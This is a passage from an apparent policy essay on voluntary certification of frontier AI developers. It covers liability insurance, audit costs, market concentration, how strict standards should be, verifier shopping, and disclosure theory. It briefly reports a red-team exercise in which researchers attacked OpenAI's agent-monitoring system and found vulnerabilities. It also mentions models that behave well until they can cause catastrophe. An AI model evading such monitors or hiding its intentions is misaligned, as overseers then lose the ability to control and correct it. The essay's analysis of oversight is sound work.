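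Governments could revoke the licences of lax verifiers, but they would need enough expertise to recognise bad technical work. Private verification was supposed to make up for governments' lack of that expertise. Under Weil's proposal, a government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and make sure that insurers could pay claims.

The insurer would judge how safe each developer was. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much. It could hire an IVO to do the technical work, but the IVO would answer to a company that would lose money if the assessment was wrong. Fire insurers had this kind of stake when they backed the early testing of electrical equipment.

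Policies would cover the whole developer rather than a single model, so they would include internal systems that a product certificate can miss. A major training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Developers that were hard to evaluate would pay higher premiums, which would give them a reason to give outsiders access.

The insurance has to be compulsory because a developer that could never pay for a disaster gains little by insuring against it. If a company has $20 billion and causes $100 billion of damage, it loses at most $20 billion, so it would rather not pay premiums to cover the other $80 billion. A mandate would also keep risky developers from staying out, as Hadfield and Clark's original proposal did. Even the riskiest developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it or stop operating. Weil's proposal is therefore more an alternative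 to voluntary certification than a way to encourage it, though insurers might well ask for certificates.

One objection is that insurers have too little data to set sensible prices. AI failures have cost from 812 Canadian dollars, when an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, to $1.5 billion, in Anthropic's copyright settlement. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, by charging more where they were unsure. But if most of the premium reflects uncertainty, careful and careless developers will pay similar amounts, and the price will do little to reward safety. Cyber insurers also checked their customers poorly, even with their own money at stake. Weil accepts that having insurers bear the risk is not enough by itself, and would make developers pay part of each loss.

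The largest losses are a harder problem. Trout and colleagues estimate that disasters costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones would be almost uninsurable. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, which makes the expected damage $1 billion a year. An insurer that capped its coverage at $1 billion would expect to pay only $1 million a year, so the premium would reflect a thousandth of the expected damage.

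Weil concedes that insurers would have no more at stake in such a disaster than a paid auditor would. But Weil argues that many of the same precautions, such as better containment during tests, prevent both ordinary and extreme losses. That is probably true of security, but less obviously true of precautions against a model that behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of extreme risks and let courts award punitive damages after near misses, when the developer could still pay.

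Another proposal is to make every frontier developer pay a share when one of them causes a disaster, as American nuclear operators must under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each developer would then have a financial reason to worry about its least careful rival. CSIS favours a version in which government money backs up the industry's, but points out that nuclear accidents happen at about a hundred known sites, whereas one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

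Some victims may also sue after the developer has gone bankrupt. Insurance helps them because the insurer still has to pay, up to the policy's limit. But many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If someone misused a stolen model three years after its developer had collapsed, the victims might have no policy to claim against. A law could require cover that continues after a company closes, though premiums would be higher.

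Catastrophe bonds could set money aside before a disaster. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors would put money into a separate legal entity and the developer would pay them regular interest. If a specified disaster occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage. If the developer went bankrupt, its creditors could not normally claim the money. But investors would need a precise definition of the disaster, and a bond worth a few billion dollars would cover very little of a trillion-dollar loss.

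## What does certification cost, and does it favour large developers?

Joining cost each of the three invented firms a fixed $5 million a year, plus whatever it had to spend on better safeguards. What a real developer would pay is uncertain because no IVO exists yet. The costs would include the verifier's fees, staff time, computing, and engineering work to fix the problems the verifier finds. The developer might also have to delay a release and let outsiders see some of its secrets.

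### What outside investigators have spent

The best-documented cost figure comes from an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. Reading them with the help of AI used about $400,000 of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, or roughly $300 per transcript. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits for these tokens free.

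The $400,000 covers only computing, not the investigators' salaries or the time OpenAI staff spent talking to them and preparing the data. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice for more data and experiments, according to a passage of their report quoted in an online discussion. The tokens probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, though, because it was running its own models. A small lab whose model was not good enough for this work would have to buy tokens from a competitor at full price.

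A certification audit would also differ in scope, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, which a verifier would presumably need to examine.

So far, donors have paid for much of the outside checking of frontier developers. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI. METR's *Updates* page reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, partly for risk assessments and incident investigations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit auditor led by Miles Brundage, charged nothing for its audit of Google DeepMind. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. If donors continue to pay, a developer's fees could be close to zero. But nonprofits with limited staff will probably choose the best-known developers first, so small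 labs might have to pay commercial auditors.

### Prices of existing schemes

There are more cost figures for older schemes. The figures for the EU's AI Act come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment and the study behind it. The FedRAMP figures come from a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress. No official body tracks prices for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, so the last row is a rough guide based on sellers' advertised prices.

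| Scheme | Estimated cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, per system | €3,000 to €7,500 | Verifying one "high-risk" AI system with a price of about €170,000 |
| EU AI Act, per company | €193,000 to €330,000, then about €71,000 a year | Setting up and maintaining a quality management system from scratch |
| FedRAMP | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars | Getting a cloud service authorised; agencies and suppliers did not all count the same costs |
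| SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Usually tens of thousands of dollars | Mainly the auditor's fee, without the company's own staff time |

None of these is a good estimate for a frontier developer. The Commission was thinking of products such as software that screens job applicants, and it made its estimates before the EU added rules for general-purpose models. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not spend months trying to break a model's safeguards.

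As a rough estimate, an audit for certification might cost in the low millions of dollars. Eight auditors working for six months, at $300,000 a year each, would cost $1.2 million. If tokens cost $400,000, and the developer's staff time for answering questions and finding documents costs another $400,000, the total is $2 million. A lighter audit could cost a fraction of that, and a continuous one would cost much more.

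### Repairs, delays and secrets

An audit can lead to repairs that cost far more than the audit itself. In October 2026, METR published the results of a test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. At $300,000 a year each, their time would have cost about $35,000, while OpenAI might have needed a team of engineers to fix the vulnerabilities. Careless firms have the highest repair costs, whether they are large or small.

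Delay, by contrast, tends to cost large companies more. Suppose a new model raises a developer's sales by 5%, and an audit holds it back for two weeks. Anthropic, with revenue of about $67 billion a year, would lose roughly $130 million in sales, while a developer with revenue of $20 million a year would lose about $38,000. But a start-up that spends $10 million a month and cannot raise more money until it has released something would spend nearly $5 million while it waited.

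The exposure of secrets is the burden of certification that is hardest to value in money. Anthropic has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they rested on evidence that readers could not see.

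Redactions keep a developer's secrets from its competitors, but those secrets could still leak if the auditor has poor security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A company with its own security department could easily arrange this, but a lab of 50 people might have to set it up from scratch for a single audit.

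It is unclear whether large or small developers have more to lose from a leak. The leading developers have the secrets their rivals most want, but a small lab may depend on a single discovery.

### The same audit at two companies

A $2 million audit would cost 10% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 million, but only 0.01% for one with $20 billion. If each keeps 40 cents of every extra dollar of sales, the certificate would have to raise sales by 25% for the small developer to break even, and by 0.025% for the large one. The small developer could therefore have excellent safeguards and still reasonably decide not to join.

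In practice, the difference would be smaller, because large companies take longer to audit. Financial audits suggest how much smaller. The GAO found that in 2004, American public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. Relative to revenue, the small companies paid about nine times as much, even though the large ones paid much bigger fees. Similarly, a developer with dozens of internal models should cost more to audit than a developer with one, if the audit covers the whole company.

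Revenue can also understate what a frontier lab can afford. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product or earning any revenue. A $2 million audit would have cost less than 0.1% of that funding.

### Do compliance costs concentrate markets?

Economists have studied this question most closely with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement, before and after regulators began enforcing the law in May 2018. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, particularly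 those owned by Google and Facebook, and the usual measure of market concentration rose by 17%.

By the end of 2018, the overall changes had faded, lasting only among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. The study measured which suppliers websites chose, not what the law cost each supplier. Websites may have dropped small suppliers because they could not tell whether those suppliers complied. A credible certificate might have solved that problem, much as eBay's badge helped little-known sellers.

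Another study of the GDPR better supports the worry about costs. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Many of the apps that left probably had few users, so the losses are less alarming than they sound for competition between established companies. They are more worrying for newcomers, because nobody can know which of the missing apps would have become popular.

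Voluntary certification should drive few small firms out of business unless customers, insurers or courts start to penalise uncertified developers. A developer that finds certification too expensive can go without it, whereas app makers had to comply with the GDPR or leave the market.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large company can profit from an expensive rule that it also has to follow, if the rule lets it raise its prices by more than its costs rise. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this theory in their 1983 paper *Raising Rivals' Costs*.

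Suppose a large developer has 100 million customers who each pay $200 a year, and several small ones have 100,000 customers each at the same price. The $2 million audit costs the large developer two cents per customer and the small ones $20. If the small developers were only just covering their costs, they now have to charge about $220. The large developer can then raise its price to $205 and still charge less than they do. If it keeps all its customers, it takes in an extra $500 million a year, compared with the $2 million it spent on the audit.

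After Mattel recalled millions of toys in 2007, some over lead paint, Congress required American toy makers to have their products tested by approved laboratories. Mattel supported the law and then got approval to use its own laboratories. Small toy makers complained that they had to pay outsiders to test every product, even those they made in small numbers. In 2011, Congress gave the smallest of them some relief. Mattel also had a damaged reputation to repair, so its support for the law doesn't prove that it wanted to hurt small rivals.

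With voluntary certification, this strategy works only if staying out is costly. In the example, the small developers could skip the audit and keep charging $200. A large developer that wanted to burden them would have to persuade governments and big customers to require certificates, or get courts to hold the lack of one against a company.

Large developers have not consistently acted as if this were their plan. The clause on missing audits that their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, wanted in SB 813 would have protected small developers as well. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked California to recognise frameworks that developers already follow elsewhere. This would lower costs rather than raise them, though companies that operate in many places would save the most.

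Anthropic's record fits the theory even less well. It endorsed SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A few months earlier, it had proposed a transparency law that would apply only to developers above a threshold, such as about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending on research and equipment. A company trying to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to ask to exempt them. Anthropic could still gain if the rules burdened mid-sized rivals, or if they prevented an accident elsewhere that would hurt the whole industry.

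Large companies may find it easier to shape the details of a standard in their favour than to shape the law itself. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 requires California to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors can object if one of them tries to write the standard around its own methods. But the large companies might all agree on a requirement that suits their size, such as a permanent internal testing team, and a small lab may not have an engineer to spare for the meetings.

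### Lowering the cost for small developers

Legislators often exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold, but exemptions can distort what companies do. American companies worth less than $75 million were at first exempt from a costly audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that some of those near the limit stayed small by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. Companies just above a threshold can also end up worst off. Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated that the share of American employers' wage bill spent on complying with regulations peaks at workplaces with around 500 employees.

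A voluntary scheme does not need to exempt anyone, but it can offer smaller developers a cheaper check, such as the lowest of the four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. Desai argues that expectations should match the risks, and that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. However, a lighter check gives buyers less information, so the cheaper certificate may also be worth less to a small developer.

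Developers can also reuse audits. SB 813 directs the state to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, provided that the reports meet the state's own requirements. Suppose a developer needs three audits at $2 million each, one for California, one for Illinois and one for a federal customer. If the first report covers 80% of what the other two require, those two cost $400,000 each and the total falls from $6 million to $2.8 million, while a start-up that needs only one audit saves nothing.

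Sharing audit costs would help small firms more. According to MINT Research, Brundage has raised the idea of pooled industry funding to finance auditing at scale. If the developers with $20 million and $20 billion in revenue paid for their two audits in proportion to revenue, the smaller would pay about $4,000 and the larger just under $4 million. Certification is voluntary, so the larger developer could refuse. It might agree if it feared being blamed for a small rival's accident, since an extra $2 million would be a cheap way to have that rival checked.

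Waiving the fee altogether has a precedent. An American company normally pays the Food and Drug Administration more than $4 million to review an application for a new drug, but a small business can get the fee waived for its first application. The agency still reviews the drug to the same standard.

The problem may also affect few companies, because training a frontier model is so expensive. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost about $40 million. A $2 million audit would have added 5% to that. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it spent about $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, a model it released in December 2024. The same audit would have added more than a third, although DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. If other labs find cheaper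 ways to train capable models, more developers will be small enough for the cost of an audit to matter.

### Small developers that are also risky

A small lab can do as much harm as a large one if its model is as capable, so revenue is a poor basis for deciding whom to check. A lab with no product could train a dangerous model and remain below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic's proposal to count research spending as well would have covered such a lab. Thresholds based on computing power also have a gap, since they miss a lab that needs less of it than its rivals to build an equally capable model.

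Paying for such a lab's audit could be a good use of public money. If a $2 million audit cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it would reduce expected damage by $10 million. A free audit would also bring in a careful small developer that could not justify a fixed cost of $5 million when it expected only $2 million of extra business from a certificate.

Removing the fixed cost would not bring in the riskiest of the three invented firms, which would still need to spend $50 million on its safeguards to gain $36 million of business. A government could also offer it a grant to cover the $14 million difference, but the careful firm paid for its own safeguards, and other developers might delay improving theirs in the hope of a grant.

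## Does a stricter standard drive developers away?

Free audits would not bring in the riskiest of the three invented firms, because reaching a standard of 7 would still cost it more than a certificate is worth. A scheme could lower the standard instead. The firms start at care levels of 8, 5 and 2. Without a liability shield, a certificate brings each firm $36 million a year, and joining costs $5 million plus $10 million for each point of care the firm has to add. A firm therefore joins only if it is at most three points below the standard.

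| Standard | Who joins | Care afterwards (careful, middling, riskiest) | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All three | 8, 5, 4 | 2 |
| 5 | All three | 8, 5, 5 | 3 |
| 6 | Careful and middling | 8, 6, 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Careful and middling | 8, 7, 2 | 2 |
| 8 | Careful and middling | 8, 8, 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Careful only | 9, 5, 2 | 1 |

Raising the standard from 5 to 6 makes the industry less careful. The middling firm improves by one point, but the riskiest firm leaves and loses its three points of improvement. The same happens when the standard rises from 8 to 9 and the middling firm leaves.

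Standards of 5 and 8 each raise care by three points in total, but the standard of 5 does so at the riskiest firm and the standard of 8 at the middling one. If each extra point prevents $40 million of harm at the riskiest firm and $20 million at the middling one, a standard of 5 prevents $120 million of harm and a standard of 8 prevents $60 million. But if the middling firm has by far the most capable model, each point there might prevent $100 million of harm. The stricter standard would then be better, because it would prevent $300 million.

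A legislature would not know the firms' levels of care, so it could easily miss its target. If it aims for 5, setting the standard one point too low loses one point of improvement, while setting it one point too high loses two. A standard that is slightly too low gets a little less from each firm that has to improve, but one that is slightly too high can drive a firm away.

Easy standards can also be useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools was too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. But even strict standards need monitoring. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a comparison of more than 400 programmes, found that members can shirk them when monitoring is weak.

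### Certification as a club

The table assumes that a certificate is worth $36 million however strict the standard is. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) explain why the value might change with strictness. They compare such a programme to a club whose members share a reputation that outsiders cannot use. One member can use it without leaving less for the others. Most of the cost of membership comes from meeting the standard.

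A stricter standard should earn members more appreciation, but fewer firms will think joining is worth the cost. More members make the badge better known, but if every firm has it, it no longer identifies the leaders.

In the three-firm example, the riskiest firm would stay at a standard of 6 if the certificate were worth $45 million instead of $36 million. Raising the standard from 5 to 6 therefore drives it away only if customers value the extra point at less than $9 million. They might well value it at less than that, since few customers could tell a developer at level 6 from one at level 5.

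Firms considering a club also have to trust whoever runs it. Potoski and Prakash describe the fear that a sponsor will tighten the rules once members have spent too much to leave. Customers fear the opposite, that the sponsor will quietly weaken the rules once the badge is well known. The International Organization for Standardization addresses both fears by requiring approval from two-thirds of the members that helped develop a standard and three-quarters of all voting members to change it. An AI scheme with such a rule would be more predictable, but it might take years to respond to a new kind of model.

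*Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) uses a mathematical model of clubs to compare programmes run by governments, industries and environmental groups. It assumes that a government cannot turn away firms that meet its standard. Under that assumption, a government may do better to leave the programme to industry if the public benefit is small, or to environmental groups if it is large. By analogy, safety nonprofits might be better sponsors than trade associations for a certificate about catastrophic AI risks. But all the firms in the model are identical, so it cannot predict whether risky firms would join.

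### Choosing a lenient verifier

When several verifiers compete, each developer can choose how strict a check to face. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines this choice for anyone who needs an outside opinion to persuade buyers. In the model, certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the applicant. A tough certifier approves less often, but its approval persuades more people.

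Suppose a verifier can measure a model's safety on a scale from −10 to 10, and every score is equally likely. Neither the developer nor its customers know the score beforehand. Customers take the average score of the models the verifier passes, add it to the developer's existing reputation, and buy if the total is at least zero.

A developer with a reputation of −2 needs the passing models to average 2. It can use a verifier that passes every score above −6, which gives it an 80% chance of success. A developer with a reputation of −8 needs an average of 8, so it has to use a verifier that passes only scores above 6, which gives it a 20% chance of success.

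The more trusted developer therefore picks the more lenient verifier. In the full model, it also makes fewer concessions to users, such as lower prices. A famous AI company might choose a lenient audit because users already largely trust it, while an unknown start-up would need a strict one to persuade them.

This arrangement works only if customers know how strict each verifier is. If they see only the word "certified", every developer will prefer the laxest verifier. A liability shield would have the same effect if it gave every licensed verifier's certificate equal weight in court.

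Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices when the product is mildly attractive. This conclusion applies poorly to catastrophic AI risks, because their basic model includes only the applicant and its users, and most victims of a catastrophe would be neither.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the theory on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in computing and telecommunications. As the theory predicts, the bodies friendliest to companies proposing a technology demanded the fewest concessions from them, such as free use of their patents. However, the sample could include only bodies that had survived, and the relationship was weaker in fields with few standard-setting bodies.

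The paper explains that when there are few certifiers, a lenient one may have to demand a lot so that users take its approval seriously, while a tough one may demand little so that strong applicants still come. Connecticut can approve at most five IVOs, so its verifiers might not rank neatly from lenient to tough.

Making certification compulsory would stop developers from leaving but would still let them shop around for a favourable auditor. Weil describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs, and Weil expects the developers to choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for auditors in this way. They also want a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms, with the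 power to revoke their accreditation.

### Why a certificate might reveal little

A single verifier would prevent developers from shopping around, but it might tell customers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models companies that know their own quality and a certifier that decides how much to reveal about it.

Suppose three AI models are worth $10 million, $40 million and $70 million to customers, who assume that any uncertified model is the worst. If the verifier certifies all three without revealing which is which, customers will pay the average, $40 million, for each. A certificate is then worth $30 million to every developer, and the verifier can collect $90 million in fees. It would earn less by publishing exact results, if it had to charge every developer the same fee. The developer of the worst model would pay nothing, and the verifier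 could collect at most $60 million, by charging the other two $30 million each.

Lizzeri finds that a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that competition can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could attract the developer of the best model by offering to prove how good that model is. Competition among AI verifiers could therefore make certificates more informative, even though it also gives some verifiers a reason to be lenient. A nonprofit that was not trying to maximise fees would also have less reason to withhold information about quality.

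Product quality is fixed in Lizzeri's model, but a developer can improve its safeguards. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri find that a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals of quality when producers choose their own quality.

Voluntary labels tend to be vague. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met the standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives the expected energy cost. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz likewise conclude in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019) that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test.

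They also find that a planner could make such a market better informed, and waste less on testing, by raising the standard. This is consistent with the three-firm table, because a higher pass mark can give buyers more information about existing products while leading fewer developers to improve theirs.

### Hidden rejections

A certificate does not reveal how many other verifiers turned the developer down first. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) describes how a credit rating issuer that disliked a proposed rating could pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the rating might never be published.

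In the model, sellers do not know how good their products are and can apply to only one certifier at a time. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, while a lenient one also passes adequate ones. The certifiers are honest, but they keep rejections secret because sellers prefer it. A seller that fails the strict test can apply to the lenient certifier after a delay.

Suppose four of ten developers have excellent safeguards and six have adequate ones. If all ten go straight to the lenient verifier, a customer who sees its certificate can assume a 40% chance of excellent safeguards. If five of them, including two with excellent safeguards, try the strict verifier first, the three that fail join the other five at the lenient one. Only two of those eight have excellent safeguards, so the chance falls to 25%. If all ten try the strict verifier first, a lenient certificate shows that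 the developer failed the strict verifier's review.

Each developer that seeks the stricter certificate therefore makes the lenient one less respectable, which gives other developers more reason to seek the stricter one too. The reverse can also happen when developers choose the lenient certificate, so two similar industries could end up favoring different certificates.

In the model, sellers are more likely to choose the lenient certifier when delay would hurt them badly or news of a rejection is likely to leak. Both conditions probably hold in frontier AI, where a few weeks matter and journalists follow every large developer. But in the model, repeating a test always gives the same result. AI evaluations are less reliable, so a developer that failed one strict audit might pass another by luck.

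### How TRUSTe's seal got worse

Edelman's study of website seals, which judged sites by SiteAdvisor's tests for junk mail and spyware, found that TRUSTe's members were less trustworthy than other popular sites. About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's confidence in a site.

Edelman also looked at old TRUSTe membership lists. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison because it covers the whole list rather than only popular sites. Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in the 1990s, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

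TRUSTe's certificate was easy to get. At first, TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, and some of its later rules repeated what the law or the credit card networks already required. It revoked only two certificates in ten years. In 2004, it investigated complaints about a company called Gratis Internet and cleared the company. Litigation by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

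TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that tough rules are unlikely when a certifier earns money from each certificate and nothing from a rejection. SB 813, which California's governor signed in September 2026, partly addresses this by barring an IVO's pay from depending on the audit's result. But an IVO would still want the client to come back the following year.

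Edelman suggests that users were slow to learn to ignore the seal, so the good reputation of early members helped worse sites that joined later. The same could happen with AI certification if the most careful developers joined first and the verifiers then relaxed their checks.

BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements. Its privacy seal had few members, and nearly all of them were trustworthy. The same organisation offered a separate reliability seal with less scrutiny, which had about 50,000 members who were somewhat less trustworthy. This pattern is consistent with a trade-off between strictness and membership, but it does not prove that scrutiny made the difference, because the two seals also covered different things.

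Edelman proposes making certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care. They would then have a reason to refuse doubtful applicants, but they would probably charge more to cover the risk.

### Tiers and larger rewards

A scheme can offer several standards instead of one. LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings, has four levels, from Certified to Platinum, so applicants can choose which level to aim for.

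Suppose an AI scheme offers a basic certificate at 5 and an advanced one at 8. If both are worth $36 million, no firm has a reason to go above 5. The middling firm stays where it is, although it would have moved up to 8 if that had been the only standard. Adding the easier tier brings in the riskiest firm, but the middling firm no longer improves.

Now suppose the middling firm sells to banks and would gain $70 million of business from an advanced certificate, while the riskiest firm sells to the public and would gain $36 million from either certificate. The middling firm climbs to 8 and the riskiest to 5, a total improvement of six points, which is twice what either standard would achieve alone. Tiers therefore work best when developers have customers with different demands.

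The riskiest firm would also leave if customers started to treat the basic certificate as second-rate and it brought the firm less than $35 million. Farhi and colleagues found that sellers could escape this stigma by using a certifier that publishes exact grades, if the grading is cheap enough. An exact grade for a frontier developer would probably be expensive and hard to defend.

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels grade audits rather than companies. Brundage and colleagues would expect more advanced developers to take stricter audits, but nobody could make them do so in a voluntary scheme.

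A government could make the advanced tier more attractive by attaching larger rewards to it. Taxpayers would bear the cost if the reward is a preference in state contracts, and injured people would bear it if the reward is protection from lawsuits.

Large rewards do not guarantee a large membership. Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs* found that the government environmental programmes with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. ISO 14001, a private standard for environmental management, had about ten times as many American members as Performance Track, a flagship programme of the Environmental Protection Agency. Yet the requirements were somewhat similar, and Performance Track offered greater rewards. Coglianese and Nash link this pattern to how agencies design their programmes. An agency that offers large rewards may also make joining difficult enough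 to cancel them out.

### Standards that rise over time

A scheme could start with an easy standard and tighten it on a published schedule. Suppose safeguards are a one-off expense, so a firm that has reached 5 spends nothing more on safeguards to stay there. The standard is 5 in the first year and 8 in the second. The riskiest firm spends $35 million and earns $36 million each year, and finishes at 8. If the standard had been 8 from the start, the firm would have spent $65 million in the first year and $5 million in the second. The total is $70 million either way, but a firm that could not afford to lose $29 million in the first year would have stayed at 2.

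The schedule fails if safeguards cost the same amount every year, as monitoring and testing staff largely do. Staying at 8 would then cost the riskiest firm $65 million a year, so it would leave when the standard rose.

Publishing the schedule in advance reduces firms' fear that the sponsor will trap them, but it also commits the sponsor to rules that may be out of date when they take effect. In the meantime, the public has only weak safeguards. That might be acceptable when the risk is a chatbot giving bad advice, but less so when a model could help someone make a biological weapon in the first year.

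### Publishing failures and expelling members

If verifiers published every failure, a developer could not quietly take a rejected model to a more lenient verifier. But the risk of embarrassment would discourage some developers from applying. At a standard of 8, the middling firm gains only $1 million by joining. If it had a 10% chance of failing, and a published failure would cost it $20 million of business, its expected loss would be $2 million, so it would not apply.

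Farhi and colleagues conclude that such a rule never hurts sellers as a group and can help them, because fewer would take a chance on the strict certifier, which makes the lenient certificate look worse. But buyers may learn less, because more sellers go straight to the lenient certifier. When sellers can choose how much effort to put into quality, the rule can also lower quality, because fewer sellers would be working hard to earn the strict certificate.

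Verifiers could instead report rejections only to each other and the state. The next verifier would know what to look for, though developers would have to trust more people with the information. Publishing withdrawn certificates would probably deter fewer applicants than publishing failures, because it affects only developers that have already passed. It would still make joining riskier, since a member could no longer leave without the public finding out.

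A scheme must also be able to expel members that stop complying, and this matters more as the standard rises. To meet a standard of 8, the middling firm spends $30 million a year on extra safeguards and gets $36 million of business. It would skip the safeguards unless that carried at least an 83% chance of losing the certificate and the year's business. At a standard of 7, skipping them would save only $20 million, so a 56% chance would be enough to deter it.

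A scheme that expels a developer loses whatever influence it had over that developer. If the riskiest firm had joined at a standard of 5 and the verifier expelled it for a lapse, the firm would have no certificate to protect and could let its care fall back to 2. The verifier would also lose a client, and with so few frontier developers it might not find another. It could suspend the certificate first and give the developer a deadline to fix the problem, but customers would have to rely on a company with known faults until the deadline passed.

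## Does staying out show that a developer is risky?

For now, a developer's absence from a certification scheme is weak evidence about its safeguards. In the economic theory of unraveling, people come to treat a firm's silence as bad news, and only the worst firms stay silent. That theory depends on several conditions, most of which frontier AI does not yet meet.

### How unraveling works

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but cannot lie. If the box has no label, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they should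 expect exactly six.

The same reasoning applies to a whole industry. Suppose AI developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay each developer whatever they believe its score to be. With no certificates, customers pay every developer the average, 50. If certification is free, a developer at 100 gains 50 by proving its score, and every other developer above 50 gains something. Once they are certified, the uncertified developers average only 25, so those above 25 get certified too. The average among the rest falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only a developer at zero has no reason to get certified.

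In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

For this to happen, disclosure has to be free and truthful. Customers must know that the firm has the information and could reveal it, and they must draw the right conclusion when it doesn't. Milgrom acknowledges that the model is extreme in assuming that the buyer can check even a statement such as "I have reported everything I know."

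In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A developer with 20 models could similarly submit only its three safest for certification. Customers should then assume that the other 17 are no safer than the least safe of those three.

### What happens when certification is costly

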